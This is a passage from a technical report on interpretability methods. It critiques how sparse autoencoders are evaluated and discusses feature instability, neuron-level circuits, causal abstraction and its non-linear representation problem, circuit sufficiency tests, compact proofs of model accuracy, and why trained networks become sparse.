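| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted SAEs match fully trained ones. One of these, the soft-frozen SAE, matches the trained SAE's editing score and nearly matches its AutoInterp score (0.88 compared with 0.90). But no single restricted SAE comes close to the trained SAE on every test, and the paper's headline comparison uses different restricted SAEs for different tests.

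The gaps also look larger when compared with the score of an uninformative SAE. Guessing gives a probe an accuracy of 0.5. With five latents, the trained SAE beats this by 0.349 and the soft-frozen one by only 0.223. The editing score also has a baseline of about 0.5, because an edit that changed nothing would fail at the intended change but leave everything else alone. By that standard, the frozen decoder barely edits at all. In a later layer of the same model, even the fully trained SAEs scored only about 0.51, so we can learn little from this test about any of the SAEs there.

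The soft-frozen directions are less random than they sound. A cosine of 0.8 leaves room for a direction of the form

0.8 × (random start) + 0.6 × (something learned),

where the two parts are at right angles. Every latent can therefore have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature of the SAE's choice. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has essentially no chance of lying within the allowed range of any latent, but this rules out only close alignment. A cosine of 0.6 may be plenty for an edit that uses many latents at once.

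When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, which leaves room for a learned part of about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.681. The test therefore seems to require only partial alignment, and perhaps very little, so a good editing score does not show that an SAE has found the right directions.

The AutoInterp and probing tests depend mainly on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder leaves the encoder free to learn, so a latent with a random direction could still fire on a meaningful set of inputs. The frozen encoder is the better control for these tests, and it does worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on AutoInterp, while the average score for the trained SAE was 0.90.

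These results are a good reason to distrust scores reported without a baseline. They are weaker evidence that trained SAEs have learned nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing the evaluation methods rather than judging SAEs.

### Different runs, different features

If an SAE uncovered a fixed list of features that belonged to the network, training it again should give roughly the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random starting weights. SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their latents between runs. SAEs trained with the absolute-value penalty were more stable than those using TopK.

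Changing the size of the dictionary also changes the features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE was incomplete. Others could replace similar latents already there.

This is harder to accept because larger dictionaries do not just add rarer features to the same list. Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the directions of the first one's latents, and found that many broke down into simpler parts. A latent for Einstein, for instance, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". As with the latent for "A AND B", rewarding sparsity favours the single Einstein latent, whether the network uses that feature or the simpler parts.

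Runs might disagree partly because each finds a different sample from a very large set of real features. That doesn't explain why a latent that looks like one feature in a large dictionary turns out to be several in a smaller one. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE's latents as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses. This seems the safer reading, since an analyst can use an SAE to find or change something in the model without having found the only correct division.

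### Tests where the answer is known

Researchers can check whether an SAE recovers the right features by building the activations themselves. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and added about 20 of them together to make each activation. They gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active ones.

When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while three other designs recovered almost none. One of the three, BatchTopK, limits the average number of active latents instead of the number on each input. It found only three of the 3,200 features with a cosine above 0.8, but still explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the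 others 7% to 9%, mostly the common ones.

An SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well with largely the wrong features. How often this happens in language models is less clear, because the artificial task is unusually hard. By the rough compressed-sensing estimate used earlier, recovering 20 active features out of 3,200 takes about 100 dimensions, which is all the SAEs had. For 160 active features out of 73,728, the estimate is about 980 dimensions, well below Gemma's 2,304. Still, TopK's success with equally common features shows that the artificial task was possible.

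The Sparse Transformer offers a fairer test. In its middle layer, every output is a sum of eight vectors chosen from 8,192, one for each active neuron. The estimate gives about 55 dimensions, and the layer has 256. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE to reconstruct these outputs and a transcoder to predict them from the layer's inputs. Each had 8,192 latents with eight active. For every neuron's output vector **v**<sub>*i*</sub>, they found the most similar learned direction **r**<sub>*j*</sub> and averaged the results:

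recovery = average over *i* of max<sub>*j*</sub> cos(**v**<sub>*i*</sub>, **r**<sub>*j*</sub>).

The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465. Perfect recovery would score 1, but 8,192 random directions would score about 0.24, because one of them usually lies fairly close to any given vector. The SAE is less than a third of the way from chance to perfect recovery, and the transcoder is a little over 60% of the way. The SAE's reconstructions were still good, with a normalised error of under 4%, and the transcoder's error was about 1%.

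This is a poor result for SAEs, because the conditions were nearly ideal for them. The activations were sparse sums of a fixed set of directions, and the SAE had exactly enough latents to represent every direction.

The transcoder's better performance is somewhat surprising, because the SAE receives the vector it has to reproduce as its input, while the transcoder has to predict that vector from different information. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the transcoder benefits from having to imitate the layer's computation, which rules out convenient but incorrect ways to divide up the output.

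Another possible explanation is that a transcoder can copy the sparse layer's own selection rule. Each computes one weighted sum of the input per neuron or latent and keeps the largest sums. The SAE's encoder has to work backwards from the layer's output, and a single weighted sum per latent separates overlapping directions poorly.

To test whether a matching design was responsible, the researchers also tried 4 and 16 active latents and two other kinds of sparsity. The transcoder scored higher every time, from 0.559 to 0.720, compared with 0.365 to 0.469 for the SAE. This rules out an exact match as the explanation, but all of these transcoders still compute one weighted sum per latent, as the layer does. A sparse transcoder would not have this advantage in an ordinary network, where many neurons are active at once. The experiment is therefore good evidence that SAEs can miss a network's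 units, but more limited evidence that transcoders would find them in other networks.

### Going back to the neurons

Ordinary neurons are clearly part of the network, but analysts turned to SAEs because they believed neurons were too polysemantic to be useful. Comparisons of circuits seemed to confirm this, since circuits made of SAE latents were far smaller than those made of what researchers called neurons. Arora and colleagues argue that these comparisons used the wrong units and an unreliable method of choosing them.

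A block of neurons in a transformer computes an activation for each neuron and then multiplies the list of activations by an output matrix:

**m** = W<sub>out</sub> **h**.

Here **h** holds the neurons' activations and **m** is the vector that the block adds to the rest of the model. In each block of Llama 3.1 8B, which Arora and colleagues studied, **h** has 14,336 entries and **m** has 4,096. Earlier studies treated the entries of **m** as the neurons.

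This makes a sparse computation look dense. If only one neuron is active, **h** has a single nonzero entry, but **m** is a multiple of one column of W<sub>out</sub>, which generally has no zeros. As in the rotated two-feature example, the number of nonzero entries depends on the axes, and only those of **h** form a privileged basis.

Arora and colleagues compared the two on subject-verb agreement. The model had to choose between "are" and "is" after "The parents" or "The parent", or after harder subjects such as "The secretaries near the cars". They chose circuits using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns, then tested them on 40 others while setting everything of the same type outside the circuit to its average value. With the same method of choosing units, circuits made from **h** were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from **m**, and almost as small as those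 made from SAE latents.

The remaining gap came from the method of choosing units. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, each with a separate activation at every position in the text, so testing them one at a time would take too long. Analysts instead estimate a neuron's importance by multiplying the change in its activation between the two sentences by the gradient, the rate at which the model's preference changes with that activation.

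The gradient can vary a lot along the way. The standard method, integrated gradients, averages it over several intermediate activations, but the result can still be noisy in a deep model. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which holds some of the model's nonlinear parts, such as its attention patterns and rescaling factors, at their values for the given sentence. This makes most of the model behave like a simple weighted sum, so one gradient calculation is enough.

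Where the model multiplies two signals together, RelP also halves the gradient. For a product *xy*, multiplying each signal by its gradient and adding the results gives

*x* × *y* + *y* × *x* = 2*xy*,

which counts the product twice.

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, so circuits of neurons were as sparse as circuits of SAE latents. The frozen model only helped to choose the neurons, which were then tested in the original model. The size of a circuit found this way is only an upper limit on how many neurons the task needs. If the ranking is poor, an analyst has to include many irrelevant neurons to get all the important ones, and may wrongly conclude that the computation is spread across the layer.

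The difference between activations and outputs also appeared in two Gemma 2 models, where circuits of neurons were competitive with circuits of SAE latents. The result therefore probably does not depend on one model or one set of SAEs. Subject-verb agreement is a simple task, though, and the model may use many more neurons for less regular tasks.

Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas example using neurons. In an instruction-tuned version of Llama, they found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital", that Lindsey and colleagues had found with transcoders in a different model. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name other states' capitals. Changing five of the six groups altered its top answer, but changing the "state" group did not. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting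 a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

The agreement between two models and two methods is some of the best evidence that these intermediate steps are real. It also means that they can be found without a sparse dictionary. The belief that neurons form an uninterpretable dense code is therefore too strong, at least for tasks like these. SAEs also leave part of the activations unexplained, whereas a list of all the neurons includes every activation.

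However, the neurons in a small circuit are not necessarily monosemantic. One neuron in the agreement circuit has a negative activation on plural English subjects and a positive one on what appear to be Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". An analyst can say what it does in an English sentence about secretaries, but a full description would also have to cover the other use. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

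A circuit can be small even when many neurons are active. In the Dallas example and similar tasks, the researchers removed 12 neurons by hand because they appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many positions in the text. These neurons revealed little about any particular task, but they contributed to the model's answers. Leaving them out makes a circuit easier to read but hides some of the most densely active parts of the computation.

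## What would show that a network carries out a describable computation?

Some kinds of evidence that a network carries out a particular computation are much easier to get by accident than others. From weakest to strongest, an analyst might show that a formula fits a unit's activity, that a probe can read a variable, that changing the variable changes the output as predicted, that the described parts are enough to produce the behaviour, that the description holds on new inputs, and that it is much shorter than what it explains. Shi and colleagues also put a successful probe near the bottom of their six-level scale.

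A small task helps to compare these steps. A network receives four on-off inputs and has to decide whether the first two are related in the same way as the last two. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. Psychologists use a version with pictures to test abstract thinking in young children and animals. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the solution as a circuit in which two gates feed a third:

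*b*<sub>1</sub> = (*a*<sub>1</sub> = *a*<sub>2</sub>), *b*<sub>2</sub> = (*a*<sub>3</sub> = *a*<sub>4</sub>), *c* = (*b*<sub>1</sub> = *b*<sub>2</sub>).

Each gate gives 1 if its two values are equal and 0 otherwise.

### A formula that fits

In 2020 Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas searched for logical formulas that describe when a neuron fires. They used images whose contents people had labelled, and joined the labels with AND, OR and NOT to match the places where the neuron was strongly active. One of their formulas was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

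A formula's score is the number of places where it is true and the neuron is active, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. Suppose a neuron is active in 100 places and "water" is true in 150, with 50 places shared. The score is 50/200, or 0.25. If adding "AND NOT blue" removes 60 of the 150 places, including only 5 of the 50 shared ones, the score rises to 45/145, or 0.31.

Longer formulas can always fit at least as well as shorter ones. With 1,000 labels, there are more than a billion formulas that use three of them, and the best of a billion will partly fit even random activity. An analyst can check for such chance fits by repeating the search on shuffled activations or on an untrained network, where SAE latents have already proved easy to label. Even a perfect fit would not show that the neuron's computation is logic-like in this report's sense, because "water" and "blue"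 are labels that people gave to the images, and the network may contain nothing that matches them separately.

Analysts can also fit rules to a network's outputs, but this tells them little about the steps in between. In the small task, the formulas (*a*<sub>1</sub> = *a*<sub>2</sub>) = (*a*<sub>3</sub> = *a*<sub>4</sub>) and (*a*<sub>1</sub> = *a*<sub>3</sub>) = (*a*<sub>2</sub> = *a*<sub>4</sub>) both give the right answer for all sixteen input combinations, because each is true exactly when an even number of inputs is on. Testing the outputs therefore cannot reveal which pairs the network compares.

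### A variable that a probe can read

A probe can't decide between the two formulas, because it can read both comparisons even from a wide layer with random weights. Reading "*a*<sub>1</sub> = *a*<sub>2</sub>" from a hidden layer therefore doesn't show that the network compares those two inputs.

Hänni and colleagues prove a version of this for ANDs, using a simple readout. Suppose every neuron has no bias and a random weight of +1 or −1 from each input. (Their theorem uses normally distributed weights, but the idea is the same.) To read *a*<sub>1</sub> AND *a*<sub>2</sub>, the probe adds the activations of neurons whose weights from these two inputs have the same sign, subtracts the activations of those whose weights have different signs, divides by the total number of neurons and doubles the result.

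If only *a*<sub>1</sub> is on, the neurons with a positive weight from it have an activation of 1. About half of them have a positive weight from *a*<sub>2</sub>, so the additions and subtractions roughly cancel. If both inputs are on, only the neurons with two positive weights are active. They make up a quarter of the layer and each has an activation of 2, so the reading is about 1. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, the typical error is about 0.05.

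Other active inputs add noise and weaken the signal, so the theorem requires sparse inputs and a scale that suits the number of active inputs. If the layer is wide enough, the readout works for every pair at once. With 1,000 features, a probe could then find 499,500 ANDs that nobody trained the network to compute.

A probe that can read two features and their AND can also read their XOR, which is true when exactly one of them is present. It can therefore also read "*a*<sub>1</sub> = *a*<sub>2</sub>", which is the negation of XOR. With only four on-off inputs, a probe can almost always read any function of the inputs from a hundred random neurons.

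In 2024 Sam Marks reported that probes could find the XORs of arbitrary concepts in language models. This was puzzling because a model seems to have no use for most of these combinations. Hänni and colleagues suggest that their theorem could explain the result. If so, the XORs are a by-product of mixing features in a nonlinear layer, and later layers may ignore them.

Readable XORs could also make a probe for an ordinary concept unreliable. Suppose an analyst trains a probe for "the statement is true" only on English texts. On these texts, "true" always has the same value as the XOR of "true" and "in French", so the probe might learn either one. If it learned the XOR, its outputs would be reversed on French texts.

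Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must contain information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the property. A probe tests only the first condition.

### Swapping a value between two runs

An interchange intervention tests whether a network uses a variable by taking the variable's value from one run and inserting it into another. This has an advantage over setting a neuron to zero or to several times its usual activation, because the inserted value occurs on a real input.

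A network adapted from an example by Geiger and colleagues shows how this works. Its first layer has four neurons:

*h*<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(*a*<sub>1</sub> − *a*<sub>2</sub>), *h*<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(*a*<sub>2</sub> − *a*<sub>1</sub>), *h*<sub>3</sub> = ReLU(*a*<sub>3</sub> − *a*<sub>4</sub>), *h*<sub>4</sub> = ReLU(*a*<sub>4</sub> − *a*<sub>3</sub>).

Let *p* = *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> and *q* = *h*<sub>3</sub> + *h*<sub>4</sub>. Each is 0 if its pair matches and 1 if it doesn't. The later layers compute

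|*p* − *q*| − 0.99(*p* + *q*),

which is 0.01 if exactly one pair matches, 0 if both do and −1.98 if neither does. The network answers no if the result is positive and yes otherwise.

On the input 1101, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is no. On the input 0100, the first pair doesn't match. If an analyst copies *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> from the run on 0100 into the run on 1101, *p* becomes 1, the result becomes −1.98 and the answer changes to yes. The three-gate circuit also gives yes if the analyst sets *b*<sub>1</sub> to 0 and leaves *b*<sub>2</sub> at 0.

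A single swap can rule out an explanation that fits every output. Suppose someone claims that *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> represent "*a*<sub>1</sub> = *a*<sub>3</sub>" instead. This comparison is false for 1101 and true for 1111, so copying the two neurons' values from the run on 1111 should change the answer on 1101 from no to yes. But both neurons are 0 in both runs, so the answer stays the same.

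If the network and the circuit agree after every change of this kind, the circuit is a causal abstraction of the network. In symbols,

τ(Run(*N*<sub>*i*</sub>)) = Run(*C*<sub>ω(*i*)</sub>).

Here *N*<sub>*i*</sub> is the network after a change *i* to its activations, *C*<sub>ω(*i*)</sub> is the circuit after the corresponding change to its variables, and τ translates the network's activations into values of those variables. Running the changed network and then translating its activations gives the same result as translating the change and then running the circuit.

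Trained networks rarely give each variable its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that learned the matching task with a vector for each object. Earlier work found no sets of neurons that corresponded to *b*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>2</sub>, but did find the two variables after rotating the axes of a hidden layer. To swap a variable in such a network, the analyst rotates the activations of both runs, copies some of the new coordinates from one run to the other, and rotates the result back.

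Distributed alignment search finds the rotation by adjusting it until the swaps produce the outputs that the circuit gives. The score is the fraction of swaps in a separate test set that produce those outputs. Because the algorithm trains the rotation to make swaps succeed, a high score is weak evidence for the circuit unless most wrong circuits would score low.

### Can any system be matched to any computation?

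In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that any physical system implements any automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states. For example, an automaton might go from state A to state B and back to A. A rock warming in the sun has a different temperature at each of three moments. If we call its first and third temperatures A and its second B, the rock goes through the same sequence. This match is easy to get because we chose the labels after seeing what the rock did.

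David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a system carries out a computation only if it divides into parts that correspond to the computation's parts, and those parts affect one another as the computation requires. They would also have to do so if one of them had been in a different state, so passing through one matching sequence of states is not enough. Warming a rock to a different temperature, for example, would not make it follow the automaton's rules. Geiger and colleagues present causal abstraction as a precise version of this requirement.

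The same difficulty arises in defining what it means for a network to encode a set of propositions. In *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2025) let the analyst match each network state with one or more assignments of true or false to the propositions' basic statements. The network encodes the propositions if they are all true in every state that it settles into or keeps returning to, and if anything else that is true in all those states follows from the propositions.

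In one example, two neurons stand for the statements A and B. Each neuron's total is 2, minus 1 if that neuron was active at the previous step and minus 1.5 if the other was. The neuron becomes active if its total is at least zero. From any starting point, the pair ends up alternating between both on and both off, so the network encodes "A and B are both true or both false". A network that settled with both neurons on would satisfy this proposition but not encode it, because it would also make A true, which doesn't follow from the proposition.

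The definition is trivial if the analyst can assign meanings to states freely. A network with a single stable state would encode any propositions that can be true together, because the analyst could assign to that state every situation in which they are true. Odense and d'Avila Garcez therefore restrict the assignments, for example by requiring one neuron for each basic statement. This prevents the problem but also excludes statements about infinitely many things, which would need infinitely many neurons. They also allow distributed codes under a looser restriction. Under either restriction, their definition concerns the states in which a network ends up, so two networks that reach those states by different computations could both satisfy it.

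Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that causal abstraction has the same weakness. They replace the rotation with an arbitrary reversible map from a layer's activations to a new set of coordinates. They then prove that any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
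- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
- every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output;
- the steps of the algorithm can be assigned to layers in the right order.

The proof covers swaps of values that real inputs can produce, which are the ones that researchers use in practice.

Such a map can exist because the activations identify the input. The map can recover the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's variables from it and put them in separate coordinates. After a swap, the reverse map only has to find activations that lead the later layers to the algorithm's answer. In effect, the map contains the algorithm, and the network only has to preserve enough information to identify the input and be able to produce every answer.

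The theorem doesn't apply to the small network's four-neuron layer because the layer's activations don't identify the input. All four neurons are 0 for both 0000 and 0011, but *a*<sub>1</sub> equals *a*<sub>3</sub> only in 0000, so no map, however complicated, could determine from this layer whether the two are equal. Language models appear to discard much less information about their inputs. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if rounding is ignored, a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different activations for different inputs. They also cite evidence that this is nearly true of trained models.

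### Perfect scores from untrained networks

The theorem only proves that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training could find one. They first used the matching task and a network with three 16-neuron layers. Rotations scored much lower in the third layer than in the first two, which suggested that the third layer no longer stored the two comparisons separately. A flexible nonlinear map scored nearly perfectly in all three layers. A nonlinear map also scored over 80% on a network with random weights, where guessing would score about 50%.

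The next experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The models read about two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and had to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded whether the giver was mentioned first or second. Only the two larger models had learned the task, but the nonlinear map matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size.

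In this experiment, even a perfect interchange score was therefore not evidence that the model used the algorithm. The result does not undermine every interchange experiment, since most use rotations or single neurons. In the 410-million-weight model, the score with a rotation rose during training roughly as the model learned the task.

One rival algorithm for the matching task copies one of the objects and then computes the answer in a single step. Its score stayed near 50% with every kind of map, even the flexible ones. The theorem suggests that a better map exists, and further experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that their nonlinear map was too small to express it.

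### The cost of restricting the map

Allowing only simple maps, such as rotations, is an obvious remedy, but it can hide real structure. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, studied by Csordás and colleagues, that had to repeat a sequence of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as an order of magnitude. With scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, for example, the sequence ABA would be stored as 1.01 in A's direction and 0.1 in B's. A later layer can recover A's two positions, first and third, from the value 1.01, but no rotation gives those positions separate coordinates. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable stored nonlinearly in this way in a large pretrained language model.

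Simple maps can also find variables that aren't there. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps combine causally unrelated features, which together behave like the variable the researcher was looking for. With one of the more flexible maps, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

Even a reversible map between on-off variables can raise doubts. Geiger and colleagues consider a circuit with two intermediate values:

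*d*<sub>1</sub> = (*a*<sub>1</sub> = *a*<sub>2</sub>) and *d*<sub>2</sub> = the final answer,

where the circuit computes *d*<sub>2</sub> directly from all four inputs. Nothing in it stands for "*a*<sub>3</sub> = *a*<sub>4</sub>", yet an analyst can obtain that value by checking whether *d*<sub>1</sub> equals *d*<sub>2</sub>. In these new variables, the circuit is the same as the three-gate one. But setting *b*<sub>1</sub> to 0 now requires fixing *d*<sub>2</sub>'s dependence on the first two inputs as well as changing *d*<sub>1</sub>, which amounts to rewiring the circuit. It seems a stretch to say that this circuit compares the second pair as a separate step.

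Running the same search on a network with random weights is a useful check on any map. If the search succeeds equally well there, the score doesn't show that training produced the algorithm. This control cannot settle every case, because a trained network may use something that a random layer already provides. When Newgas froze a random first layer and trained only the readout, the network as a whole still computed ANDs. Restricting the map to rotations doesn't remove all doubt either. Sutter and colleagues sometimes got a higher score with a rotation than the model's own accuracy, so the rotation may have learned part of the task.

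Researchers who train probes have long faced the same tradeoff between flexibility and evidence. Some compare a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on arbitrary labels, and others count the bits needed to describe the probe and its errors. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers never agreed on how complex a probe should be, and they recommend deciding case by case for causal abstraction too.

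### Are the described parts enough?

A variable may have the predicted effect and still be a small part of what produces the answer. To show that a circuit is enough, analysts usually remove everything else and check whether the behaviour survives. But removing parts can create behaviour as well as reveal it, as the circuit that pruning found for a nonsense task shows.

Suppose four parts of a model add +3, −3, +2 and −2 to the score of one answer relative to another. The total is zero, so the model scores the two answers equally. If an analyst keeps only the part that adds +3 and sets the others to zero, the remaining circuit scores the first answer much higher. A search over thousands of parts has many chances to find such a circuit, because it can keep some effects and remove the ones that cancel them.

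A stricter test is to remove many subsets of the parts outside the circuit. If those parts don't matter, the answer should stay about the same whichever ones are missing. In the example, keeping the +3 and removing each subset of the other three parts in turn gives preferences from −2 to +5, so the proposed circuit fails. Analysts can choose the subsets at random or use an adversary, an algorithm that searches for the subset whose removal changes the answer most.

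An adversary with too much freedom would also reject correct circuits. For example, a network might have 1,000 irrelevant parts, each of which adds 0.01 or −0.01 at random on every input. Removing all of them typically changes the total by about 0.3. An adversary that removed only the positive ones would change it by about 5, which could easily reverse an answer.

Researchers who split a network's weights into simple components have used both random and adversarial removal. They limit the adversarial version by removing the same subset for every input in a batch. With a batch of 100 inputs, the best choice of subset in this example would shift the total by only about 0.4 on average, because a part that adds 0.01 on one input often subtracts it on another. Removing parts that have a consistent effect can still cause a larger shift, but those parts belong in the circuit.

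The stricter test will probably produce larger circuits, because analysts can no longer leave out parts whose effects happen to cancel. It also has to use inputs that differ from those used to choose the circuit, or a circuit that passes may still depend on a shortcut.

### Does the description hold on new inputs?

An ordinary test set may be too similar to the training data to expose a bad explanation. In the experiments on Pythia, the nonlinear maps worked on new sentences, even when the model was untrained. But when Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for training and another for testing, the scores were low. The maps had apparently learned something about particular names instead of a general way to find the variable. The theorem gives no reason to expect a map to work on inputs it was not built for.

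Testing a description on new inputs is most informative when it predicts something surprising about them. For example, the explanation of how a weight-sparse model counts brackets correctly predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones. A rule fitted only to the model's correct answers would not have predicted those errors.

Errors also raise the question of which description is right. Suppose a network follows the three-gate circuit except on one kind of input, where it treats two different objects as the same. An analyst could say that the network carries out the three-gate computation but sometimes makes a mistake, or could add the exception to the circuit and call the result a perfect match. Under the strict definition of causal abstraction, the network implements only the amended circuit. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler circuit may still explain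 more, partly because simpler accounts may tend to predict better. The simpler circuit also allows the analyst to say that the network misrepresents the two objects, which would make no sense if every mistake became part of the rule.

An analyst could abuse this freedom to defend any circuit by calling the circuit's failures the network's mistakes. A fair comparison has to count both the length of the description and the number of cases it gets wrong. An amended circuit that needs a new exception for every few inputs is turning into a list of what the network does.

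### Is the whole description short?

The description also has to include the map between the network and the formula. The three-gate circuit takes one line to write, but a flexible map can be larger than the network. One of the nonlinear maps for the matching task had ten layers with a hidden size of 16 and, by a rough count, several times as many weights as the network it was supposed to explain. A rotation of 16 coordinates, by contrast, can be specified with 120 numbers. If analysts count the map's size as part of the description, they don't need to ban nonlinear maps. They can accept a complicated map when it shortens the rest of the description by more than it adds.

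Some networks would fail this test even if they computed only logic, because Adler and Shavit's counting argument shows that almost no long, ordered list of ANDs has a short description. An analyst could still explain how such a network uses its neurons and briefly describe any one of its ANDs.

Jason Gross and colleagues proposed a way to measure understanding that includes everything an explanation needs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), they explained how small transformers find the largest number in a short list, then used those explanations to prove that the models reach at least a certain accuracy.

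Suppose a model's task is to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. One could prove its accuracy by running it on all 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. This proof requires no understanding of how the model works, but it is very long. If the model works by attending most strongly to the largest number and copying it, much of the proof could instead consist of checking that the model attends more strongly to the larger number in each of the 2,016 possible pairs. This proof is shorter because it relies on an explanation of how the model works. If the explanation is wrong, the proof fails or guarantees only a low accuracy.

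Gross and colleagues wrote 102 strategies for proving guarantees about a model's accuracy and tested them on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave guarantees closer to the models' real accuracy. Proof length is a promising measure of this understanding because an analyst can't shorten a proof by leaving the difficult part in a map they haven't examined.

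The main obstacle was the part of the weights that no explanation covered. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all the small leftover effects push towards the wrong answer. A thousand unexplained effects of 0.01 would usually add up to about 0.3 if their signs were random, but a proof that doesn't use any information about the signs has to allow for 10. These allowances build up from one step to the next, so a mostly correct explanation may give almost no guarantee for a larger model. A weak guarantee therefore doesn't show that the explanation is wrong. A strong guarantee also doesn't identify every intermediate variable, because the proof concerns the model's accuracy and not the effects of changing its activations.

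## Is sparsity itself evidence of logic-like computation?

An AND of several conditions is true less often than any one of them. If three independent features are each present on 10% of inputs, all three occur together on only 0.1%. A network that works by combining conditions should therefore have many units that are rarely active. Sparse activity also helps such a network, because its neurons can share the work of computing many ANDs only while few features are active at once.

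Elhage and colleagues conjecture that a trained network imitates a larger, sparser one, which would extend this argument to networks whose neurons look dense. If that larger network were a logic circuit, a sparse dictionary fitted to the real network's activations could recover the circuit's variables, most of which would be false on any one input.

Sparsity does not by itself show that a computation is logic-like, because sparse features need not be binary. In the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, a feature that is present can have any strength between 0 and 1. These networks also did arithmetic in superposition, such as taking absolute values.

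A code can also represent an "and" without computing one. *From superposition to sparse codes* gives a definition from Paul Smolensky's work of 1990, in which a network represents two statements together by adding their patterns of activity:

Ψ(*p* AND *q*) = Ψ(*p*) + Ψ(*q*).

The pictures of an elephant and a pink ball roughly fit this equation. But the sum only lists the two facts. An AND gate would produce something extra when both were true, and the equation has no term for that.

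### Sparsity without logic

Brains may be sparse to save energy. In 2003 Peter Lennie estimated that firing uses so much energy that only a small share of cortical neurons, possibly less than 1%, can be substantially active at once. This limit applies whatever the neurons compute. Engineers impose a similar limit when they penalise activity or use a TopK gate. The Sparse Transformer's designers set the number of active neurons per layer to eight, so each layer would have eight even if the model had learned nothing.

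Sparsity that nobody imposed looks like better evidence. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) studied transformers with ReLU neurons, including T5, which processes text, and ViT, which classifies images. Before training, about half of the neurons were active on a typical input, as expected from random weights. After training, an average of 3.0% were active in T5 and 6.3% in ViT. In the first layer of one T5 model, about 93.5% of the neurons fired on fewer than 10% of tokens, but every neuron fired sometimes, so the low average did not come from a few active neurons and many dead ones.

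Li and colleagues then checked whether the sparsity came from structure in the data. They trained ViT on real images with random labels, and on images made of random pixels. In both cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active. A network could memorise these examples, and one might describe memorisation as a long list of logical rules. So in another experiment every image and every label was random, and the network never saw the same pair twice. It had nothing to learn, because the best strategy was to ignore the image. The share of active neurons in the middle layers still fell from about 50% to between 10% and 20%, and the first four layers became sparser than they were with real images.

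Part of the explanation is what happens at the start of training. Suppose neuron *j* has activation *a*<sub>*j*</sub> and adds *a*<sub>*j*</sub>**v**<sub>*j*</sub> to the network's output, where **v**<sub>*j*</sub> is a random vector. If the target is **y** and the loss is half the squared error, the slope of the loss with respect to an active neuron's activation *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is

Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *a*<sub>*j*</sub>(**v**<sub>*i*</sub> · **v**<sub>*j*</sub>) − **v**<sub>*i*</sub> · **y**.

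Random vectors are as likely to point towards each other as away, so every term averages to zero except *a*<sub>*i*</sub>‖**v**<sub>*i*</sub>‖<sup>2</sup>. This term is positive, so lowering the activation lowers the loss. Intuitively, an untrained neuron adds noise to the output, and the quickest improvement is to lower its activation. Li and colleagues prove this for the last hidden layer at the first step of training. Their proof doesn't explain why activations stay low later, once the output vectors are no longer random.

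Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, offer an explanation that covers deep networks throughout training. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and the randomness in ordinary training favours flat solutions. Inactive ReLU neurons contribute to flatness, since slightly changing the weights into one of them has no effect on the output. In a simplified version of their result, if the loss is equally sensitive to every active neuron, then

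number of active neurons = *G*/(‖**x**‖<sup>2</sup>*g*<sup>2</sup>),

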